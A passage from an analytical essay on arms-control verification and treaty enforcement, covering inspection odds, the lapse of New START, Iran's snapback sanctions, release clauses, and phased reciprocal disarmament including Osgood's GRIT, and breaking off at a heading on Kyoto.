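If each inspection has an independent probability p of 20% of detecting an ongoing violation, the chance of detecting it is about 67% after five inspections and 89% after ten. The first detection takes 1/p inspections on average, which here is five. That takes six months at ten inspections a year, or two and a half years at two a year.

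Smaller violations are much harder to find. If the state overloads 2% of its missiles, ten inspections have only an 18% chance of finding an overloaded missile. For Russia, with about 500 deployed missiles and bombers, 2% would be ten missiles. Random checks therefore work best against the large violations that matter most militarily.

The formula assumes that the violation continues throughout, that inspectors recognise it when they see it, and that the inspections are independent, meaning that a miss on one visit doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If the state keeps its extra weapons at a site that isn't on the list, every visit misses them for the same reason. Suppose the violation is equally likely to be at a declared base, where each visit has a 40% chance of finding it, or at an undeclared site, where no visit can find it. A single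 visit still has a 20% chance of finding it, but ten visits now find it only about half the time, and another ten would barely raise that chance.

More inspections also produce more false alarms. If each visit to an honest state had a 3% chance of turning up something that looked like cheating, ten visits would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A government that punished every anomaly without asking for an explanation would often punish an innocent partner.

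### How New START's checks ended

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic, and each completed only two of its 18 that year. They kept exchanging data and notifications. According to Bugos, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, they discussed how to restart inspections from mid-2021 but could not agree. The consultative commission last met in October 2021.

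Russia stopped all cooperation with inspections in August 2022. PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* describes this as a protest against American support for Ukraine. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's foreign ministry complained at the time that the United States had unilateral advantages, and said that the Americans had tried to inspect without prior notice.

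In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said it would not resume unless France and Britain joined arms control talks and the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits but stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld its own data update that March and stopped sending notifications in June.

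Satellites and other intelligence could replace only part of what the two sides had lost. The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. Three annual reports in a row could not confirm that Russia was within the limit, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*.

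Small movements near a limit are hard to interpret without notifications. Between March and September 2020, Russia's declared total rose by 121 warheads while launchers on both sides moved in and out of maintenance or upgrade. If the total had started close to the limit of 1,550, a similar rise would have exceeded it, perhaps without any decision in Moscow to build up. The State Department accepted that inspections and data would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number. It also did not find that Russia's non-compliance threatened US national security.

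In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government made no formal reply, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

Accounts of what replaced New START conflict. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the old limits, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, also found no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations on limiting the two arsenals.

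Russia's foreign minister has said that Moscow will stay within the old limits if Washington does. To check that Washington is complying, Russia can watch American silos and submarines from a distance, but it can no longer send anyone to count the warheads.

The American, Russian and Chinese leaders discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no limits. Trump wants China in any new agreement, but China insists that the United States and Russia make substantial cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have 5,000 or more each.

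### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It provides for no inspections and requires no baseline declaration. A government that suspects another of a violation can consult that government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had no right to visit, so they could doubt the story but not disprove it. Their best evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director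 of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

Inspections might have shortened that lag, but probably not to the few months that New START's inspectors would have needed to find a large violation. An extra warhead is a violation whatever its owner intends, but biological research can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose, so an inspector with full access to a laboratory could still leave unsure, as Roberts pointed out. The Soviet programme shows how long a violation can last when nobody has the right to inspect, but it is weaker evidence of how much inspections would have found.

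### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Even states that intend to comply have reasons to refuse inspectors. A list of missile bases that proves a country is within its limits could help an enemy choose targets, and an inspector who examines a warhead closely enough to confirm that it is real may learn how it works. A country with few weapons may have more to fear from inspection, because its deterrent depends more on keeping some of them hidden.

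One way to reduce the problem is managed access, in which the host restricts what inspectors see but must still let them answer their question. Under New START, hosts could hide the shape of re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they re-enter the atmosphere, by covering them, but inspectors had to be able to count them. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets hosts shroud equipment, shut down computers and offer access to a random selection of rooms.

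Counting rules can reduce the need for inspections. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although some can carry 16 to 20. Neither the United States nor Russia normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an accurate count would have required opening the storage bunkers to inspectors. The rule avoided this but left many weapons uncounted. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 weapons available for its bombers.

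A ban can also make inspections unnecessary. New START barred the United States and Russia from converting missile defence silos into silos for long-range missiles. Russia then had no need to check American defence silos for such missiles, and the United States didn't have to let Russian inspectors into them.

These methods work when inspectors need to verify only a narrow fact. For example, they can count warheads under a cloth that hides the design. In a biological laboratory, the details that a host most wants to hide, such as which strains it studies and how it grows them, may be the ones that reveal the laboratory's purpose. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheaters.

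The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory soon. It points to a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use government or commercial satellites to verify each other's launchers and track their bombers. Since satellites can't count the warheads on a missile, such a treaty might have to return to START I's method of assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Both sides could check the resulting ceiling, but a missile carrying fewer warheads than its assigned number would still count as the full number.

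## Treaty clauses that release a state when others fail to perform

Many treaties specify when a party may stop performing because another has failed to, and general treaty law provides a rule for those that don't. These clauses take the place of the refund in an assurance contract, but they excuse a state from performing only from the day it invokes them.

### The general rule

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states respond to a "material breach" (FCDO 1980). A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Whether a violation is material depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, so one hidden missile could be a material breach of a ban on missiles.

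When one party to a two-party treaty breaches it, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If the treaty has more than two parties, the options depend on which of them are responding.

| Who responds | What they may do |
|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty between itself and the violator |
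| Any party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend its own obligations towards everyone |

Disarmament treaties are the standard example for the last row. If one of five states rearms, the other four face a threat they had agreed not to prepare for. A treaty can replace these rules with its own. The rules don't apply to humanitarian protections, so a state may not mistreat protected people because its enemy has done so.

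The procedure is slow. A state must normally announce its intended action and wait three months. If another party objects, the parties to the dispute have 12 months to settle it, after which either can request a conciliation commission. The commission has another 12 months to report, and its report is not binding. A state that wants to act sooner can claim special urgency, or stop performing and cite the breach only when another party complains.

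States that suspend a treaty must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. This duty is hard to meet when the treaty limits arms, because a state that stops observing the limits will often start building more weapons.

### A reserved right to use poison gas

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their production or storage. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026), this wording made the treaty a contract, so a state attacked with gas could reply in kind. Many governments made this explicit in reservations. The Protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, violated it. As NTI, a research group on weapons of mass destruction, points out, the result was in effect a promise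 not to use the weapons first.

A ban on using gas in war is close to the best case for a release clause. Soldiers usually notice a gas attack quickly. Each state keeps its own gas weapons, so its threat to retaliate is believable and it gives up little by waiting to use them until another state does.

Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas during the Second World War but did not use it against each other in battle. Fear of retaliation is a common explanation, though many officers also thought gas had little military use. The ban was less effective when the victim had little means of retaliating. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although all four countries had joined the Geneva Protocol.

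The later treaties banning biological and chemical weapons altogether use the words "never under any circumstances", so one party's violation does not free another to use these weapons. Zanders reports that most states have withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting these treaties. A state that has destroyed its stocks couldn't quickly retaliate in kind anyway, so it has to rely on other responses, such as sanctions or conventional force.

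### Naval limits that rose when outsiders built

The naval treaties of the 1930s included release clauses in case a country outside the agreement built more ships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Under Article 21, the "escalator clause", a party that thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security could announce how much it would add to its own fleet, then build the additional ships. The other two could make proportionate increases in the same type of ship.

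Britain could therefore respond to French construction without leaving the treaty. But doing so would also have entitled Japan to build more, which might have worried the United States far more than the French ships did.

Japan then left the naval treaty system. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan refused. The United States switched to 16-inch guns for its new battleships, but Britain kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered because it wanted its ships sooner.

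The 1936 treaty had an escalator clause too. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building beyond the limits, and Japan refused to say. They used the clause to raise the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons. Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and was hiding its size. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941. The first American ship built to the new limit, the *Iowa*, followed in February 1943.

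The clause let the three governments act on suspicion, without proof of what Japan was building. But they had already lost time designing smaller ships, and they underestimated what they had to match.

### How snapback reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, also included China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The American delegate told the Council that Iran would lose two thirds of its uranium-enriching centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

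Sanctions relief came in stages, and Iran had to act first. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. In January 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, and the UN, the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions. Restrictions on arms were to last until October 2020 and those on missiles until October 2023. The resolution would expire on 18 October 2025.

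Restoring UN sanctions would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under the Iran nuclear deal's snapback provision, any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member still in the deal could therefore restore them by vetoing the resolution to continue relief, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains.

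The trigger was self-judged, since it required only that one participant believe Iran had failed to perform. A state that used snapback also risked ending the agreement it was trying to enforce, because Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing.

### The American exit and the failed attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. Snapback could only restore penalties on Iran, so Iran could not use it against a state that withheld relief. Iran's remedy was to stop performing as well. It waited a year while European governments tried to preserve some trade, then began exceeding the deal's limits step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with a limit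 of 3.67%. It had no right to reclaim the uranium it had sent to Russia.

In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do this by naming it as a participant. It said that its 2018 departure from the deal, a non-binding political arrangement, could not change the resolution.

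Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, and its president declined to act. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but few other governments treated them as in force, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021. Iran has since argued, in a document from its UN mission, that the Council "confirmed" that the United States had no standing, but the Council never ruled on the question. The episode shows that even an automatic clause depends on other states accepting that it was validly triggered.

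### The European trigger of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom would lose the right to use snapback when the resolution expired. On 28 August 2025 the three countries, known as the E3, notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance (E3, 2025). According to a UK government policy paper, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the deal's limit and included over 400 kg enriched to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90%.

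The same paper cites more than 60 IAEA reports over six years as evidence of Iran's violations. The IAEA had therefore detected the violations quickly, and nearly all of the delay came from the decision to respond. The Europeans had spent much of that time trying to revive the deal, which snapback would probably have ended.

On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return until 18 April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

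Russia, China and Iran dispute that they did. They make two main arguments:

- **The Europeans skipped a step.** Iran says that they went to the Council without completing the deal's own dispute procedure. The Europeans had started that procedure in January 2020, but the parties disagree about whether it ever finished.
- **The Europeans had lost the right.** Russia told the Council in March 2026 that they had forfeited it through their own "chronic violations", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. France replied that it had never violated the deal.

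The three European countries had a stronger case than the United States had in 2020, because they had never left the deal and the resolution required only that a participant believe there was significant non-performance. But the second argument has some force as a matter of fairness, because Iran began breaking the limits after losing much of the relief it was promised. Under a clause that depends only on Iran's performance, it doesn't matter who stopped performing first.

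### After the sanctions returned

The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles (The Times of Israel, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Under snapback, no state could veto the return of these measures, but Russia and China could still veto the decisions needed to enforce them. They blocked the appointment of a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension for its panel of experts, although 11 members voted in favour (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).

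Iran did not return to compliance. After the sanctions came back, it abandoned an agreement it had reached with the IAEA earlier in September 2025 on how to resume inspections. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Britain's delegate told the Council in 2026 that Iran had since June 2025 kept inspectors out of all its nuclear facilities except the Bushehr power station. The IAEA can no longer verify where the enriched uranium is.

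Snapback is only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the Europeans triggered snapback, and attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. That conflict has paused without a settlement.

Reports conflict on whether Iran is currently discussing its nuclear program. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), reports that Iran's foreign ministry denied on 15 November 2026 that it was discussing any nuclear details. The Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* describes talks through mediators that have stalled over the uranium. It reports that Iran's foreign minister ruled out sending the uranium abroad and asked what use an agreement would be if the other side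 broke it two months later. Iran agreed to send uranium abroad in 2015, and its experience since then may be one reason it now refuses, because a state can resume enrichment if a deal fails but can't count on getting back the uranium it shipped away.

### A disputed breach and the end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban had no end date.

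In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was under 500 km and made its own accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Neither side accepted the other's explanations, and the treaty had a commission for discussing such disputes but nobody to decide them.

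In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that the treaty required. President Putin announced the same day that Russia would suspend its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

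If Russia was cheating, release freed the United States from a ban that only it was keeping. But release also made the missile lawful, so Russia no longer had to hide it or argue about its range, and could openly build others. Release may also have suited Washington because China, which had never joined the treaty, had many missiles in the banned range. Trump mentioned this when he announced that he would withdraw. A state that wants to leave for its own reasons has an incentive to find a breach, and outsiders may struggle to tell a pretext from a sincere complaint.

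### What release protects and whom it harms

In the two-state model, a state that restrains itself alone gets S per period, and each state gets P once restraint has collapsed. A right to stop limits how long the faithful state has to accept S. Compared with never having had a treaty, it still loses

(P − S)(1 − d^L)/(1 − d),

where L is the detection lag and d the discount factor. With P = 1, S = 0 and d = 0.9, the loss is 1 if the lag is one period and about 4.7 if it is six. Any lasting gain that the cheater uses against the faithful state adds to this.

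A release clause works badly against small violations if the only response it allows is to abandon the whole agreement. This helps explain why the European parties to the Iran nuclear deal waited six years to use snapback, which restored UN sanctions. The 1930 London Naval Treaty was more flexible, since a party could exceed the limit for one type of ship and keep the other limits. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties similarly allows states to suspend part of a treaty.

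Between two rivals, a state that stops performing after a breach puts pressure on the state that cheated, but with a global public good, most of the harm from stopping falls on other states. In the earlier example, ten countries each spend $5 billion on emission cuts worth $1 billion to every country. The table shows each country's net gain in billions of dollars after one of them cheats.

| | The cheater | A faithful country that responds | Each other faithful country |
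|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| One faithful country stops cutting | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| All nine faithful countries stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one complying country stops cutting, the cheater loses $1 billion and the other eight complying countries lose $8 billion between them. The country that stopped gains $4 billion, so the others may suspect that it was looking for an excuse. If all nine stop, the cheater loses everything it gained from their cuts, but each of the nine also gives up $4 billion. They would therefore rather keep cutting without the cheater, which is Barrett's objection to threats of collective collapse.

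Article 60's option of suspending a treaty with the violator alone doesn't help with emissions, because no country can direct its emissions at another. Trade agreements are easier to enforce this way. If a World Trade Organization member breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation, the injured country can get permission to raise tariffs on that member's goods alone, up to the value of the harm.

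## Phased and reciprocal steps in arms control

A state that stops carrying out an arms agreement because its rival has cheated cannot get back what it has already given up. Dividing the concession into steps limits that loss. Suppose two states each agree to scrap 100 missiles. If one scraps all 100 before the other starts, it could lose them for nothing. If they take turns scrapping ten at a time, neither will ever have scrapped more than ten missiles more than the other.

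Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes two donors who are each willing to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to keep the money once the other has paid, and because each knows this about the other, they may never reach agreement. If they split the gifts into small payments, each can test the other's good faith cheaply. Both can also see how much they would lose by breaking off early, which takes most of the risk out of the first payment.

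The state that goes first can lower its risk further by opening with half a step. If A scraps five missiles, B scraps ten, A scraps ten and so on, with A scrapping its last five at the end, the gap between their total cuts never exceeds five missiles.

All this assumes that each state soon learns what the other has done. Suppose two states each agree to scrap 100 missiles, act at the same time, and need six months to confirm each step. If they confirm each step before taking the next, ten steps of ten missiles take at least four and a half years. Five steps of 20 take at least two years but double the number of missiles a state can lose if its rival cheats. If the states instead scrap ten missiles every month without waiting, an honest one may scrap about 60 before it discovers that its rival has scrapped none.

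Equal steps may not carry equal risk. Ten hidden missiles matter little against a rival that still has 90 but could be decisive against one that has none.

Threats can also be divided. Schelling observes that a recipient may not believe a donor who threatens to end all aid over a small misuse of funds, whereas a threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse is credible. An all-or-nothing release clause doesn't allow small penalties, so a violator can cheat in small steps, none large enough to justify ending the treaty.

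### The last step

Suppose a state loses 1 unit of benefit a year for each missile it gives up and gains 2 for each missile its rival gives up. If both states scrap all 100 of their missiles in ten equal steps, each ends up with a net gain of 100 a year. But at the tenth step, each state does better by keeping its last ten missiles, because the other has no eleventh step to cancel in response. Both can foresee this, so neither expects the tenth step to happen. The ninth then becomes the last step, and the same reasoning rules it out, and so on back to the first.

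Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, analyse exchanges in which neither side can take back what it has given. They mention disarmament as an example that comes close, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. The only way to punish a cheater is then to withhold future steps. Let r be the value to a state of each missile its rival gives up (2 in the example), d the discount factor and s_t the size of step t. A state will take the step only if

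s_t ≤ (r − 1)(d·s_(t+1) + d^2·s_(t+2) + …).

The right-hand side is what the state stands to gain from all the remaining steps. It is zero at the final step, so the condition fails there.

The condition can hold if there is no final step and the steps keep shrinking. When losses and gains are proportional to the cuts, as they are here, each step in the fastest schedule that meets the condition is 1/(rd) times the size of the one before. With r = 2 and d = 0.9, that ratio is five ninths.

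| Step | Scrapped at this step | Total scrapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 24.7 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 82.9 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 90.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 99.7 |

A first step of 44 missiles is a large gamble on a rival whose motives are uncertain. The states could start with 20 instead and make each later step a fifth smaller than the one before. The condition still holds, but they would need 14 steps instead of six to pass 95 missiles. The steps can't shrink faster than they do in the table, because the later ones would be too small to make the early ones worthwhile. If rd is 1 or less, neither state will take even the first step.

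States cannot scrap part of a missile, so a real schedule of reductions has a last step. Smaller steps make that last step smaller, and even a modest benefit from continued good relations may then be enough to ensure that states take it.

States may never reach full cooperation, even without a final step. In one example from Lockwood and Thomas, a state's payoff is the size of its rival's cut minus half the square of its own, so each further cut lowers its own payoff by more than the last. Both states would do best at a cut of 1, but the fastest workable schedule only approaches a cut of d, the discount factor. States with a discount factor of 0.8 never get beyond 80% of the best level. As they near that level, another pair of cuts would add almost nothing to their joint payoff, while a state that skipped its cut would still avoid the full loss from making it. The shortfall disappears as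 states become more patient.

Lockwood and Thomas also find that being able to undo a little of what they have done helps states. A cheater gains more because it can reverse earlier steps instead of merely stopping, but the other side can also punish more severely. In their model, the second effect is stronger when states can undo only a small amount.

A single step sometimes works better than a series of reciprocal ones. Schelling suggests that two countries wanting to keep each other's forces off an island may have to destroy its military usefulness, after which neither needs to trust the other. But this suits a concession that can be completed in one act, and most arms reductions leave each side able to rebuild or hide something.

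### Contributing in rounds

Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, tested whether people give more when they can give in stages. They put participants in groups of three and gave each person six chips worth 10 cents each. Every chip put into a group account paid 5 cents to each of the three members. If the account reached 12 chips, each member received 70 cents, including a 10-cent bonus for completing the project.

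In a single round, a member gains nothing by giving more than two chips, even if they would complete the project, so three self-interested members can't reach 12. With four rounds, they can reach it by each giving one chip a round and stopping if anyone falls short. A member who follows this plan ends up with 90 cents, while one who breaks it gets between 70 and 85 cents, depending on when. The bonus solves the last-step problem here by making the final chip worth giving. Without the bonus, the theory predicts that nobody will give anything, however many rounds there are.

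Participants gave more over four rounds than in one, but apparently not for these reasons. The increase did not depend critically on the bonus. People also gave about as much when they were not told what the rest of their group had given, although in Schelling's argument each side must watch the other. The experiment therefore supports dividing a contribution into steps, but it does not show that mutual monitoring makes this work. People playing for less than a dollar may simply give more when asked several times, but a government deciding whether to disarm probably would not.

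### Osgood's graduated reciprocation

A schedule of matching cuts requires an agreement before anyone acts. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one state to begin alone. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Two later accounts, Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) and the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

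1. The state publicly announces a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
2. It announces a concession and then carries it out. The concession should be small enough to leave the state secure, but too clear for the rival to dismiss.
3. It invites the rival to respond in some form, without making the concession depend on a response.
4. It continues for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't answer or causes trouble elsewhere.
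5. If the rival makes a comparable concession, the state makes a larger one.
6. If the rival never responds, the state can reverse what it has done.

Osgood wanted the concessions to cover science, culture and trade as well as weapons, and to come at times and places the rival couldn't predict. He described the result as an arms race in reverse. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay on the same strategy, opens with the similar idea that the arms race was itself a series of unilateral steps, each responding to what the other side had done or was suspected of doing.

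Tit for tat, a rule from game theory, is simpler. A player cooperates first, then copies whatever the other player did last. Two players who follow it do well if they start on good terms, but if they are already hostile, each keeps copying the other's hostility. A single misread action can also set off a long exchange of retaliation. A state following GRIT can break out of both situations because it keeps making concessions for a while even if its rival does not reciprocate, though a hostile rival can take advantage of this.

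A state may lose little by persisting with small concessions. In the two-state model, each state receives 3 per period under mutual restraint and 1 under mutual hostility, while a state that restrains itself alone receives 0. Suppose a state makes a tenth of the full concession, losing 0.1 per period, and waits five periods for an answer. When d = 0.9, the total loss is about 0.4 in present value. If the concession leads to lasting mutual restraint, the state gains 2 in every later period, which has a present value of about 11.8. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is more than about 3.5%.

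That estimate is optimistic. States would probably move from a small concession to full restraint over several rounds, not all at once. The rival may also see the offer as a sign of weakness and hold out for more. Schelling recognises that proposing a bargain can make a state look overeager, and suggests that a history of successful small bargains protects against this. Rivals in a crisis are unlikely to have such a history.

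If a concession is small enough to be safe, a state that has no intention of disarming can make it too. Osgood expected insincerity to become obvious before long, which is one reason for continuing beyond the first step. An insincere state has to give up more in a series of concessions than in a single gesture.

### Kennedy's initiative of 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests while the two sides negotiated, and within ten days of the speech they agreed to set up a hotline. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that summer. According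 to the Belfer Center, the two countries later made matching reductions in military budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear weapons material.

Few of these steps were hard to reverse. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, neither side gave up anything that would close off its future options. Either side could have resumed atmospheric testing, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. Atmospheric tests were also easy to detect from abroad because they spread radioactive debris.

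The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in "The Kennedy Experiment" that the initiative slowed by the autumn partly because it had worked too well, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. The Soviet Union began to offer initiatives of its own, so Washington had to respond or see the new mood fade, and it risked losing control of the process. He also cited West Germany's growing objections and the approaching election year. Allies and voters may therefore limit how far a government can take a sequence of concessions it has started. But the Belfer Center post argues that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson, so the process may have slowed less than he thought.

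It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. According to the Belfer Center post, Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. If Bundy was right, the episode shows how a rival may respond to a unilateral concession, but it did not test the full procedure.

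The larger doubt is whether Kennedy's pledge caused the Soviet replies. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and in the same speech Kennedy announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a test ban. The two superpowers had also been discussing a hotline before he spoke. The test ban and the hotline might have come without the pledge. The halt in Soviet bomber production is better evidence that the pledge had an effect, because it came soon afterwards and was not part of the talks, though Khrushchev may have had other reasons for it.

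### Three later attempts

The table compares Kennedy's initiative with three later cases.

| | First step | Reply | How others could check | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | US halt to atmospheric tests | Soviet restraint on tests and bombers, then a treaty | Radioactive debris, for tests | Low |
| 1985–87 | Soviet halt to all nuclear tests | None in kind | Seismic instruments | Low |
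| 1991 | US withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons | Similar Soviet withdrawals | No agreed inspections | Low for weapons in storage, higher for those destroyed |
| 1994 | North Korean freeze on plutonium production | Fuel oil, and work on two power reactors | International inspectors at the frozen sites | Low for North Korea, while the oil could not be recovered |

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to following Osgood's rules when he stopped nuclear tests in 1985. He announced the halt publicly, invited the United States to join and extended it several times even though the United States kept testing. Moscow even let private American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site. But the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing weapons and said it couldn't adequately verify a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, and the United States stopped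 only in 1992, when Congress intervened.

Soviet persistence and openness to checking were therefore not enough to make Washington reciprocate. Washington was already benefiting from Soviet restraint, and reciprocating would have meant giving up tests it valued. Osgood's procedure has little to offer against a rival in that position, except the hope that public opinion will make refusal politically damaging. The Soviet Union lost little by trying, because it could resume testing.

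In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar measures just over a week later, along with a new suspension of nuclear tests. This exchange was faster than any treaty could have been, and it covered weapons that are difficult to count. But without agreed inspections, neither side could confirm what the other had done, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises.

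Better relations probably explain more in this case than in 1963. The Cold War was ending, and the two countries had signed a treaty that summer to cut their long-range weapons. A failed coup in Moscow had also left American officials worried about who controlled Soviet warheads, so Bush had reason to withdraw American weapons if that would encourage Gorbachev to gather up his own. Improved relations may have made Gorbachev's reply possible, but its speed suggests that Bush's announcement affected its timing and content.

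These cases don't separate the two explanations well. The best test of GRIT would be a concession made while relations were still bad. The Soviet moratorium began in roughly those conditions, and it went unanswered.

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium separation plant at Yongbyon, and the United States arranged deliveries of fuel oil and the construction of two power reactors less suited to making weapons material. The freeze held at the sites inspectors monitored. However, construction fell far behind schedule, and American officials later concluded that North Korea was secretly working to enrich uranium, a separate route to a bomb. The deal collapsed under President George W. Bush. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the separation plant.

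The steps also came in an unfavourable order, with the largest concessions on both sides near the end, whereas the schedule in Lockwood and Thomas's model puts the largest steps first. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past nuclear activities until much of the construction of two new reactors was finished, or finish dismantling its old facilities until both reactors were complete. Meanwhile, it kept its used reactor fuel in storage, with the plutonium still in it. The Iran deal of 2015 reduced the danger from stored nuclear material by having Iran ship out most of its enriched uranium before the main sanctions relief.

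## Kyoto's penalties and Canada's withdrawal

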